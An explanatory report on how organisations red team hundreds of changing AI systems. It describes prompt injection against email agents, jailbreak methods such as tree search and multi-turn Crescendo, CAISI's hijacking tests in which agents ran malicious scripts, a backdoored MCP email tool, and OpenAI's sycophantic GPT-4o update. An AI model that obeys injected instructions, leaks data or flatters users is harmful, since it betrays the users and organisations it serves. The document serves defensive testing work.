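# Coverage and depth in red teaming many AI systems that change often

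## What do coverage and depth mean when an organisation has many AI systems?

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by acting as an attacker, or as a user who runs into its failures, to find harmful behaviour. A company that runs one chatbot can have a few experts test it for a few weeks. A company that runs several hundred AI applications, and changes many of them every month, has to decide which ones the experts will test and what kind of testing the rest will get. That decision trades coverage against depth. Coverage is the share of systems, versions, risk types and attack types that testing has reached. Depth is how much skill and time testers put into finding the failures of one system that are hard to find, and how much they adapt their testing along the way.

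### One assistant and its parts

A company might have an AI assistant that reads its email and can send messages. When an employee asks it to summarise the morning's mail, a connector (a link that lets an AI system read from an outside source such as email, files or a database) opens the mailbox. A search component picks out the relevant messages, and their text becomes the retrieved data. The application combines this text with the employee's request and the system prompt (standing instructions from the developers), then sends it all to the model, the trained network that writes the reply. If the request requires action, the model can call a tool, a function such as one that sends a message or runs code. Filters check incoming and outgoing text and block what looks like an attack or forbidden content. Permissions determine which mailboxes the assistant may open and whom it may write to.

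An AI system is all of this together. An organisation's portfolio is all the AI systems it runs or is responsible for. People tend to call a system an agent once it can use tools to act on a user's behalf, though vendors apply the word loosely.

A failure can occur in any part of the system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, describes a video-processing application that relied on an outdated media component, a piece of ordinary software. An attacker could have used a malicious video file to exploit it and gain access to internal resources. The paper also notes that the same language model could serve as a creative-writing assistant or summarise patient records, with far more at stake in the second case. Even if testing the model alone finds no failures, most of the email assistant therefore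 remains unexamined.

### What counts as an attack, and as a success

A benchmark scores models on the same test inputs in the same way, which makes it easy to compare many of them. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can find harms that no existing test covers and harms that arise only in one setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the two as complementary, since a red-team finding can become an item in the next benchmark. Testers do not always act as attackers. The Microsoft team has posed as a person in distress talking to a chatbot, and as an average user asking an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses. The team generated 50 images per prompt to count how often the generator depicted each gender.

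Deliberate attacks include jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets a model to produce something its rules forbid. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the system reads divert it from its user's task. With the email assistant, a jailbreak would come from the employee using it, while an injection can come from any outsider who knows the company's email address. If the assistant follows the hidden instructions and, say, forwards a confidential figure, the outsider has hijacked it. A tester who only types into the chat box won't find out how the assistant handles a hostile email. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also separates the two attacks in its taxonomy, listing jailbreaking as one kind of direct prompting attack and giving indirect prompt injection its own class.

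Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate, the fraction of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack succeeds. Somebody has to decide what succeeded, and for thousands of attempts that work often falls to a judge model, a model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set the parts out formally. A system L with configuration φ turns a prompt P into a response L(P; φ), and a judge J marks that response 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. In the simplest case, with one attempt on each of n prompts, the rate is

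ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ; φ); Pᵢ)

A difference in any symbol in that line can make two published rates differ. The configuration φ includes the system prompt and the sampling settings, so when developers rewrite the system prompt, testers have a new target. The judge J stands in for the verdict the organisation wants, such as that of an expert applying its policy. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that judge models were good enough for simple judgements, such as identifying hate speech, but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity.

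The reported success rate also depends on the unit of counting. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker with 20 tries gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report could correctly give the same system's success rate as 5% per attempt or about 64% per scenario of 20 attempts.

Where in the system an attack has to arrive also affects its measured success rate. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest against a simulated email assistant much like the one above. They counted a submission as successful only if the search component retrieved the attacker's email, the defences failed to detect it, and the assistant called its send-message tool with the right recipient and content. Of the 208,095 distinct prompts, about 29,000 (roughly 14%) triggered the tool, and about 3,000 (1.4%) also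 got past the defences. The first rate measures the model's behaviour and the second measures the system as a whole.

### Four axes that multiply

Each axis of coverage corresponds to a question about the email assistant. Has anyone tested it, or only the customer chatbot (systems)? Did the test come before or after last month's new model (versions)? Did the testers look only for leaked data, or also for unauthorised messages and harmful advice (risk types)? Did they try only jailbreaks, or also injected emails (attack types)?

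The number of combinations to test is the product of the numbers of systems, versions and risk types. An organisation with 200 systems, 12 versions of each per year and 10 risk types has 200 × 12 × 10 = 24,000 combinations a year. Testing each one with five types of attack raises the total to 120,000. Models also give different answers to the same input, so one attempt per combination provides little evidence.

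Many of these combinations do not need testing. A model too weak to decode an encoded message will not follow the instructions inside it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider such tests a likely waste of resources. An assistant with no tools cannot send anything to anyone. Many systems share a model, and many versions differ from the last by only a line in the system prompt. Testers can safely skip a version if it brought no material change, meaning a change large enough that they can no longer rely on an earlier result. If they are unsure, they can run a regression test, which they repeat after each change to see whether a failure that was previously fixed or absent has appeared. The figure of 24,000 therefore overstates the necessary work, perhaps by a great deal, but someone still has to know which combinations to leave out.

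A coverage figure also means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. A company that tests all 200 systems once a year for all 10 risks can report 100% coverage of its systems, but it has tested 2,000 of the 24,000 combinations, or 8.3%.

Depth is hard to count this way. In shallow testing, testers replay the same fixed list of attack inputs, called a static test set, against each system or version. An adaptive attack goes deeper because the attacker revises it in response to how the target behaves. An expert who spends weeks on one system can chain several weaknesses together, as the Microsoft team did in an operation that began with finding an application's internal functions and ended with extracting private user data.

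The LLMail-Inject contest gives an idea of how much effort it takes to test one system in depth. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. They knew which defences they faced and got feedback on each submission. Between the phases, the organisers strengthened the defences and added a blocklist against earlier attacks and their paraphrases. All of this effort went into one simulated assistant, though combining four retrieval set-ups, five defences and two models gave 40 separate targets in the first phase alone. The contest also covered only one kind of harm, an unauthorised message, which at the hardest level had to include a confidential figure from another email. It did not test whether the assistant gave bad advice or misreported what was in the mailbox.

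### How large portfolios are

Two hundred systems is a realistic number for a large organisation. The US government keeps an inventory of its AI uses, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 3,611 across 56 agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447, NASA 425 and the Department of Veterans Affairs 367. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), large agencies (those with more than 15,000 employees) reported an average of 211 uses, up from 114 a year earlier.

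The 3,611 entries are self-reported, and many are not running systems. Only 1,818 were deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and FedScoop notes that agencies had already retired roughly 9%. The list also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Published growth rates differ because they start from different totals. Government Executive gives 105%, starting from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings gives 69%, which its percentages imply is measured from about 2,130.

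Agencies marked 445 of the uses as high-impact, a label for AI that serves as the principal basis for an outcome. They must provide information about pre-deployment testing and monitoring for these uses, so the label works as a rough risk tier, a group of systems that get the same amount of testing because a failure would do similar harm. Brookings found that some of the required information on risk mitigation was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed, so an organisation can know that a system is important and still have an incomplete record of what anyone did to make it safe.

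Most figures for how many AI systems a company has come from the company itself or its suppliers. The New York bank BNY had 117 AI solutions in production in October 2025, 75% more than a quarter earlier, and over 100 agents, according to PYMNTS's *BNY Accelerates Deployment of AI Solutions and Agents*. By the following April, it had 140 agents and four times as many AI solutions as a year before, according to Trivedi's *BNY reports 140 AI agents* (2026). BNY's undated *Technology & Innovation* page gives a figure of more than 400 AI-enabled solutions. This count includes predictive analytics and anomaly detection, so it probably includes systems with no language model. In a review of its customers' projects, Microsoft (2026) reports that the technology company Atos has 19,000 agents and the retailer Chow Tai Fook has over 400. Both companies build their agents on software that Microsoft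 sells.

Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, an announcement that Fortune (2026) covered on 9 March, claims visibility into an even larger number of agents, more than 500,000 inside the company. It also claims that they produce more than 65,000 responses a day. If both figures describe the same agents, the average agent responds about once every eight days, and most must be close to idle.

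An expert's week is poorly spent testing an idle agent, but an agent's use can grow quickly. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) describes a new agent that became the most widely used in the company within weeks and had 58,000 active users. Microsoft has too many agents to review manually, so its administrators prioritise them by their permissions, connectors and patterns of use.

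These organisations all count in different units. A "use case" may involve several agents, and an "agent" may be anything from an application with access to customer records to a prompt that one employee wrote and saved. The numbers therefore cannot be added up or ranked, but they do show that portfolios in the hundreds are common among large organisations and that some run to the tens of thousands or more.

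The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts far higher numbers, with an average global Fortune 500 enterprise using over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That would be a ten-thousandfold rise in three years, and Gartner's release includes no method for checking it. The forecast is a weak basis for planning, but the existing counts are enough to show the difficulty.

The supply of expert testing is much smaller. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's team carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, and that by then the growing volume and scope of the work had made fully manual testing impractical. That is about 26 products a year. At the same pace, testing each of 200 systems once would take between seven and eight years, and a system with 12 versions a year would change about 90 times between tests. Doubling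 the team would cut that to about 45 changes if the number of systems stayed the same, but BNY's count of AI solutions quadrupled in a year.

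## Which changes make a red-team result out of date?

A red-team result describes one configuration of a system at the time of testing. In the previous section's notation, a response is L(P; φ), where L is the system, φ its configuration and P the prompt. Seven kinds of change alter L or φ: replacing the model, editing the system prompt, adding a connector, changing a tool, adding to the data the system retrieves, retuning a filter and widening a permission. A result can also go out of date even if the system hasn't changed, because attackers have found a better P.

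An out-of-date result may still be correct. An assistant that resisted 95 of 100 attacks in March may still resist 95 in June after a change of model, but nobody knows until someone tests it again. How much doubt a change should raise depends on which part changed and which failures the testers were looking for.

### A replaced or updated model

A new model can change almost any behaviour that testers measured, because the model processes everything the rest of the system sends it and generates text and tool calls in response. An experiment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, shows how people who only rerun their old tests after an upgrade can draw the wrong conclusion.

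CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent encounters a prompt injection while doing a user's task, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task instead. The tested agents ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

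The upgraded model resisted the existing attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the workspace tasks. They measured the attacks on held-out tasks to make sure they didn't work only on the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not used to develop them.

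The model was the same in both measurements, so the rise from 11% to 81% came entirely from better attacks. An organisation that reran its old test set after the upgrade would have recorded a real improvement against those attacks but learned little about the new model's own weaknesses. CAISI gives no figure for the earlier Sonnet under attacks developed against that model, so the experiment does not show that the upgrade made agents easier to hijack overall.

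That model is now two years old, and Anthropic has replaced it several times. Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's much later models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco put 7,826 harmful requests to each model using two automated methods. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the promising ones and rewrites them based on the target's replies. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker model reframes the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models judged the response harmful.

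| Success rate per attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, child-safety requests | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Tree search, cybersecurity requests | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

A company that assumed its Fable 5 results held for Fable 5.1 would have underestimated some risks and overestimated others. Persuasion worked about 18 times as often on the newer model, while child-safety failures under tree search fell by nearly half. Part of the overall difference arose because Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of attempts, against 76.4% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply can't be harmful. When only attempts that drew a reply are counted, the gap for tree search is much smaller, with success rates of 9.74% on Fable 5 and 12.07% on Fable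 5.1. The gap for persuasion remains large, at 0.69% against 9.50%.

Franco also used a newer attacker model for the Fable 5.1 round, which could have raised that round's rates. A stronger attacker would not explain the fall in child-safety failures, but it could explain some of the rise in persuasion. Franco therefore treats the direction of the change as reliable and its size as uncertain.

Customers who moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could see a new version number, but providers also change models without renaming them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT. The company began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several training changes that had each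 looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly listed sycophancy as something to check in hands-on testing, and no launch evaluation measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the user data and later called this the wrong decision.

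OpenAI changed the system twice more while repairing it. Late on Sunday 27 April, it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Someone testing ChatGPT over those few days could have encountered the updated model, the updated model with a different prompt, and the old model, all under one name. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT the previous May.

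Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes without an announcement. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) hourly for more than four months. Their method sends the single letter "x" and records the log probabilities that the model assigns to possible first tokens, or word fragments, of its reply. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compare averages over repeated requests. If āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in one set of requests and b̄ᵢ its average in a later set, the distance between the two sets is

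S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

over the n tokens observed. To judge whether S is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the requests between the two sets many times and recalculate it. In laboratory tests, this could detect a model that had received a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 147 endpoints at six of the ten providers for a combined total of about 31 years and found 36 likely changes, a little more than one per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 a year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. These are mostly companies that host other developers' models, so the figures may not hold for OpenAI or Anthropic. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software. It requires log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents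 a method that needs only the output text and applies it to 131 endpoints from 34 providers. It lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure as reasons providers change models, often without notice.

### An edited system prompt

Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes and needs no training run, but it can make a red-team result out of date. Suppose the email assistant from the previous section has an instruction to ask the employee before sending anything, and a developer deletes that line because staff find the question tiresome. A hidden instruction that used to produce a puzzling request for confirmation now makes the assistant send a message without asking. A test record that lists only the model's version would not show this change, because the model is still the same.

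A prompt change can abruptly alter a chatbot's behavior, as happened with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version that answers users on the social network X. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, calls the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock.

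xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025). Chauvin and colleagues count three cases in 2025 in which users on X received an altered Grok prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The May failure required no jailbreak or injection, so an accurate test of Grok's resistance to both on 13 May would have been irrelevant to what users saw the next day.

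Developers edit prompts often, mostly as ordinary maintenance. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software projects on GitHub. Developers made most of them while building features, and documented only 21.9% of the changes in commit messages, the short notes that accompany a change to the code. A safety team that relied on those notes to find prompt edits would have missed nearly four in five. The study also found that edits could introduce logical inconsistencies into a prompt.

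Commercial prompts can change by far more than a line. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and compared successive versions in five series from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They found that thousands of words changed per release, counting a replaced passage as both a removal and an addition. Most of the 407 prompts are leaked or reconstructed, and only the vendors can confirm their accuracy. Anthropic itself published 31 of them between July 2024 and May 2026, about one every three weeks across several models.

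In the same study, a simple classifier assigned 58% of the words to instructions about tools and procedures, 12.4% to formatting and style, and 5.4% to safety policy. These shares give some idea of what an edit is likely to change, but they are rough because the classifier was right on only 35 of the 48 passages used to check it. A change to formatting rules probably leaves most security results valid. Changes to tool instructions deserve more suspicion, even when nobody thinks of them as safety changes, because those instructions govern when an agent may act.

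### A tool that changes after approval

Many AI systems reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server offers a set of tools with written descriptions, which the application passes to the model so that it can choose what to call. A tool's code and description can both change after someone has approved the tool. New code can do something different with the data it receives. The writer of a new description can hide instructions for the model in it, as an outsider can in an email.

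A change to a tool's code or definition does not necessarily trigger a new approval. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, notes that a tool's provider can alter the code on its own server without notifying the application. If the tool's name and version string stay the same, the user may not be asked to approve it again. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to these systems, reports that applications do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. It lists other ways to get the same result, such as redirecting the tool's traffic to an attacker's machine or compromising a component that the server depends on.

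In September 2025, an update to a tool called postmark-mcp added a backdoor that copied its users' emails to the developer. Postmark, an email-delivery service, has an official MCP library. Someone else copied the library and published it under the same name on npm, a public repository of software packages. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the release of version 1.0.16 to 17 September. One new line of code in that version sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Postmark stated that it had nothing to do with the package and that the attacker had built trust over 15 versions before adding the backdoor.

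A red team that tested an email assistant with version 1.0.15 of the tool would have found that the tool worked and found no leak. With version 1.0.16, the model would have made the same call, with the same recipient and text, and the email would have arrived, but the tool would also have sent an extra copy. Testers who looked only at the assistant's replies and tool calls would have missed the copy. To find it, they would have had to inspect the new code or the outgoing mail.

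Accounts of the case tend to describe a longer legitimate period and more affected organisations than the evidence supports. Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but by The Hacker News's dates this one turned malicious after two days. Koi's estimate of about 300 affected organisations assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, while The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. The package was also an impersonation from its first version, so checking who had published it could have exposed it before the backdoor was added.

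*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the 21,643 tool servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. Some 40.6% had changed silently at least once, meaning that their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan regards most of these moves as routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

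The 51.1% figure excludes the majority of servers, which have published only one version. The servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days up to late July 2026 and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Three quarters of the entries observed for long enough never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

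That concentration makes an average rate misleading. On a typical day, about 1.465% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on entries at random, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

which is three times what Bharti measured, because the same servers changed again and again. An organisation that used the daily average to plan its retesting would overestimate how many of its tools had changed and underestimate how often the busiest ones did.

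Both studies count changes to what a server advertises. The registry holds neither the tool descriptions that the model reads nor a record of what the tools do, so Kraishan and Bharti could not observe the changes that matter most to a red team. *ProbeID* (2026) comes closer to observing them, using a script that replayed the same calls to live tools for 77 days. In one series, drift in output rose from 0.10 after a day to its maximum of 1.00 after 55 days, although the pinned version had not changed. Drift isn't necessarily a fault, and it doesn't always come from the server. One tool that lists accessible directories began returning a different list because of a change on the researchers' own machine.

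### Connectors, data, filters and permissions

A new connector gives attackers another place to put their text. If the email assistant gains access to a shared drive, anyone who can put a file on the drive can try to hijack the assistant. The earlier tests with hostile emails remain valid for emails, but they didn't cover instructions that attackers hide in spreadsheets or document comments.

Wider permissions can make a red-team result out of date even if the attack success rate stays the same. If an administrator lets an assistant read the whole finance department's mail, an injection that worked 5% of the time may still work 5% of the time, but the successful attacks will expose far more. New abilities can also create failures that testers could not have looked for before. When CAISI gave its agents access to a command line on a simulated computer, it could test whether an attacker could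 get them to download and run a program from an untrusted address. It also added tests for mass theft of user data and automated phishing. The agents frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three.

An average attack success rate can hide the risk added by a new tool. In CAISI's tests of five attack tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's files for ransom, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt and more often with repeated attempts, but success varied widely by task. Running a malicious script was among the most consequential tasks and had a high success rate. An agent without a command line could not have run the script, so a team that added a command line would need to test that task separately.

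The data a system retrieves changes constantly, often without any decision by its developers. Whether the email assistant's search component retrieves a hostile email depends partly on which other messages it is ranked against. The data also determines how much an attacker could steal. No team could retest an assistant after every incoming email, and most emails would give it no reason to. But adding a new body of data is a reason to retest, particularly if outsiders can write to that data or if it holds secrets that the earlier data did not.

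Filters can account for much of a system's measured safety. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the defences stopped about nine in ten of the prompts that had made the assistant call its send-message tool. If a company with a comparable system loosened its filters because they were blocking too many genuine customer emails, its attack success rate could rise as much as tenfold with the same model, prompt and tools. If the company tightened the filters instead, the old result might overstate the danger from attacks, and testers would need to check whether the assistant still handled legitimate mail.

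These changes can also create a risk together that none of them creates alone. Suppose a team tests and approves two assistants. The first reads messages from strangers but cannot send anything, so a hijacker has no direct way to get data out through a message. The second can send messages but reads only its own user's notes, so a stranger has no obvious way in. If the team then merges them, a hostile email could cause the combined assistant to leak a file. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes the same problem in training, where changes that looked beneficial individually had a different effect together.

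### Attackers who learn while the system stands still

From early 2023 into 2024, a website called JailbreakChat let people upload jailbreaks and vote on which ones worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses the votes as a signal of each jailbreak's success over time. Once an effective prompt reached the top of the page, people with no skill at writing jailbreaks could copy it. The risk to a chatbot could therefore rise from one week to the next even if its developers had made no change to record.

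CAISI's second measurement is an example of this kind of learning under controlled conditions. The model, the simulated tools and the kinds of task stayed the same, but a few skilled people raised the success rate from 11% to 81% with new attacks. If criminals had done the same work, an organisation using a similar agent would have faced much greater danger even though it had changed nothing. The 11% figure would still have been accurate for the old attacks.

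A rise in the measured rate could come from a weaker system or a better attack, so testers need to separate the two. Two versions of the system and two sets of attacks, one old and one new in each case, give four possible measurements. Replaying the old attacks on both versions isolates the effect of the system change on those attacks. Running both sets of attacks on one version isolates the effect of what the attackers have learned. CAISI reported every combination except the new attacks on the old model. Franco changed the attacker model along with the target, so there are only two measurements for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and they differ in both system and attacker. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would fill one of the gaps, but Franco notes that nobody has done it.

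Retesting a system only when it changes does not protect an organisation against new attacks on the current version. A system that nobody has changed for a year may have the oldest and least reliable test results in the portfolio.

### Improvements, harmless changes and failures that persist

Many changes do no damage. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 tool servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, although the scanner would miss disguised ones. Some of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected may have come from new hardware or serving software rather than a deliberate change to the model. Running a full red-team exercise after every such change would take up experts' time on differences that don't affect safety.

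Model upgrades have often made systems safer, at least against known kinds of attack. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for resistance to jailbreaks. The score rose from 70.54 for Claude 3.5 to 98.46 for Claude 4.5, from 51.35 for GPT-4o to 90.21 for GPT-5, and from 47.36 for Grok 3 to 78.07 for Grok 4.1. These scores average three attack methods, one of which, PAIR, rewrites its prompts in response to refusals. On PAIR alone, GPT-5 scored 75 and Grok 4.1 only 38, so the averages partly reflect how well newer models handle easier attacks.

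*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and likewise reports that attacks succeeded less often on newer models, especially within one family. For prompt injection, *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. It concludes that newer or more capable models are not consistently more robust. An organisation that kept using its GPT-5 result after moving to GPT-5.4 would probably have overestimated the danger. It might then have spent expert time on a problem that the upgrade had reduced, or held back a system that had become safe enough to use.

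Studies that look at more than one kind of failure find mixed results across model versions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by language models, reviews earlier such studies. One tried seven kinds of task on two releases each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, three months apart in 2023, and found both improvements and declines. Another followed 12 models from three families and sorted their security flaws into those that persisted across versions, those that developed differently between families, and those that returned or worsened.

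Some failures persist through many model changes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Participants succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and some attack strategies worked across several model families. Replacing one of these models with another could have cut the success rate considerably but would not have removed the vulnerability.

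A record of a successful attack tends to stay useful for longer than a clean result, where testers found nothing. If a hidden instruction hijacked last year's email assistant, testers can try that attack on this year's, and there is a fair chance that some version of it still works. A clean result depends on the model, prompt, tools, data, filters and permissions at the time of the test, and on the attacks the testers knew.

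## How does automated red teaming work, and what does it cover?

An organisation with hundreds of changing systems has to repeat its tests far more often than experts can by hand. In automated red teaming, software does most of this repeated work. It writes or selects the attacks, sends them to the target and judges the replies. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview by researchers at the bank Capital One, describes a design that many of these programs share. An attacker model writes an attack, a judge evaluates the target's response, and the attacker model uses the evaluation to revise the attack.

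### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company wants to test its email assistant. Testers choose a goal, such as making the assistant send a confidential figure to an outsider. The attacker model then writes an email containing a hidden instruction. The program puts the email in a test mailbox, asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and collects the reply along with any messages the assistant tried to send. A judge decides whether the figure leaked. If it didn't, the attacker model receives the reply and the judge's score and writes a different email. The program stops when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. It records each attempt and the version of the system tested, so testers can replay a successful attack after the next change.

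In symbols, the attacker A writes each new prompt from the goal g and the history of earlier prompts P, responses r and scores s:

Pₜ₊₁ = A(g; P₁, r₁, s₁; … ; Pₜ, rₜ, sₜ)

When testers replay a static test set, the next prompt does not depend on the system's earlier responses.

Purpura and colleagues describe several kinds of judge. Keyword matching takes little computation and is easy to control, but it misses harmful replies that use other words. A trained classifier handles varied wording better, but it needs examples of the particular harm and is less reliable on new ones. A judge model needs only written instructions, which is why so many programs use one, but its mistakes misdirect the whole search. With the email assistant, testers can avoid some of these problems by checking whether the test mail server received a message containing the figure.

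When revising an attack, the attacker can start a new conversation for each attempt, or continue the same one and use what the target has already said. Crescendo continues the same conversation, starting with harmless questions and moving towards the forbidden request over several turns. A program that sends only single messages would miss any failure that needs this build-up.

### From fixed lists to agents that plan

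Red teaming tools differ in how much of this loop they automate. The simplest replay a static test set. More automated tools use an attacker model to search adaptively for a prompt that works. The most automated use an agent to plan the whole assessment, including which attacks to try and what to do after they fail.

NVIDIA maintains garak, an open-source scanner that illustrates the simplest level. In garak, a "probe" sends a set of prompts and a "detector" checks the responses. According to a December 2024 version of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the program runs every probe by default and asks for ten responses to each prompt. One sample result counts 840 responses, which would come from 84 prompts. Repetition helps catch intermittent failures. A prompt that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. NVIDIA now describes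 a mix of static, dynamic and adaptive probes, so garak does more than replay fixed prompts.

PyRIT, a toolkit from Microsoft, supports adaptive search. Its parts, listed in Microsoft's *User Guide*, correspond closely to the steps of the loop. Datasets supply the goals, attacks generate the prompts, converters translate or re-encode them, targets connect to the system under test, scorers evaluate the responses, and a memory stores the results. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* explains how a team can bundle attacks, datasets and scoring into a reusable "scenario" and run it against each system in turn. PyRIT also has a graphical interface for attacking a system by hand, so the same records can hold both automated and expert work.

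Promptfoo suits teams that want to test whenever developers change an application. A team describes the system and the kinds of attack in a configuration file, and the program generates the attacks and grades the responses. OpenAI announced that it would acquire the company behind Promptfoo, and says that people at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use the company's tools. Promptfoo's project page now describes the tool as part of OpenAI and still open source under the MIT licence, so companies that use it to check OpenAI's own models can inspect how it grades them.

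All three projects are active. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026*, dated 9 November 2026, lists their latest releases as PyRIT 1.1.0 (4 September), garak 0.17.1 (16 October) and Promptfoo 0.125.1 (25 October). Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* also lists PyRIT 1.1.0 as current.

Static replay remains useful because every version of a system gets the same inputs, which makes the results easy to compare. It misses attacks tailored to the target, though, as CAISI's hijacking experiment showed. Adaptive search can find some of those attacks, but its results are harder to compare between runs.

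### A program that remembers which attacks worked

An adaptive search that starts from scratch each time wastes effort on attacks that have already failed against similar targets. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a program that records its attempts and adds new attacks to its library.

The memory has three parts. A long-term store holds earlier test cases and the attacks used on them. A table tracks each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses, and which sequences of attacks have worked together. A short-term record lists what the program has already tried on the current case. When a new case arrives, the program retrieves similar old ones, and a language model uses their history to choose the next attack. The model sometimes picks a rarely used attack in case it works better than its record suggests.

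A second agent expands the library. It searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaks, scores them for novelty and reported success, and writes code for the promising methods. If a new attack succeeds on less than 30% of a small validation set, the agent reworks it. The researchers started the library with four attacks developed by people, and the agent added eight.

Zhou and colleagues tested the program on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Each success rate below is the share of requests for which the judge found harmful output in the final result.

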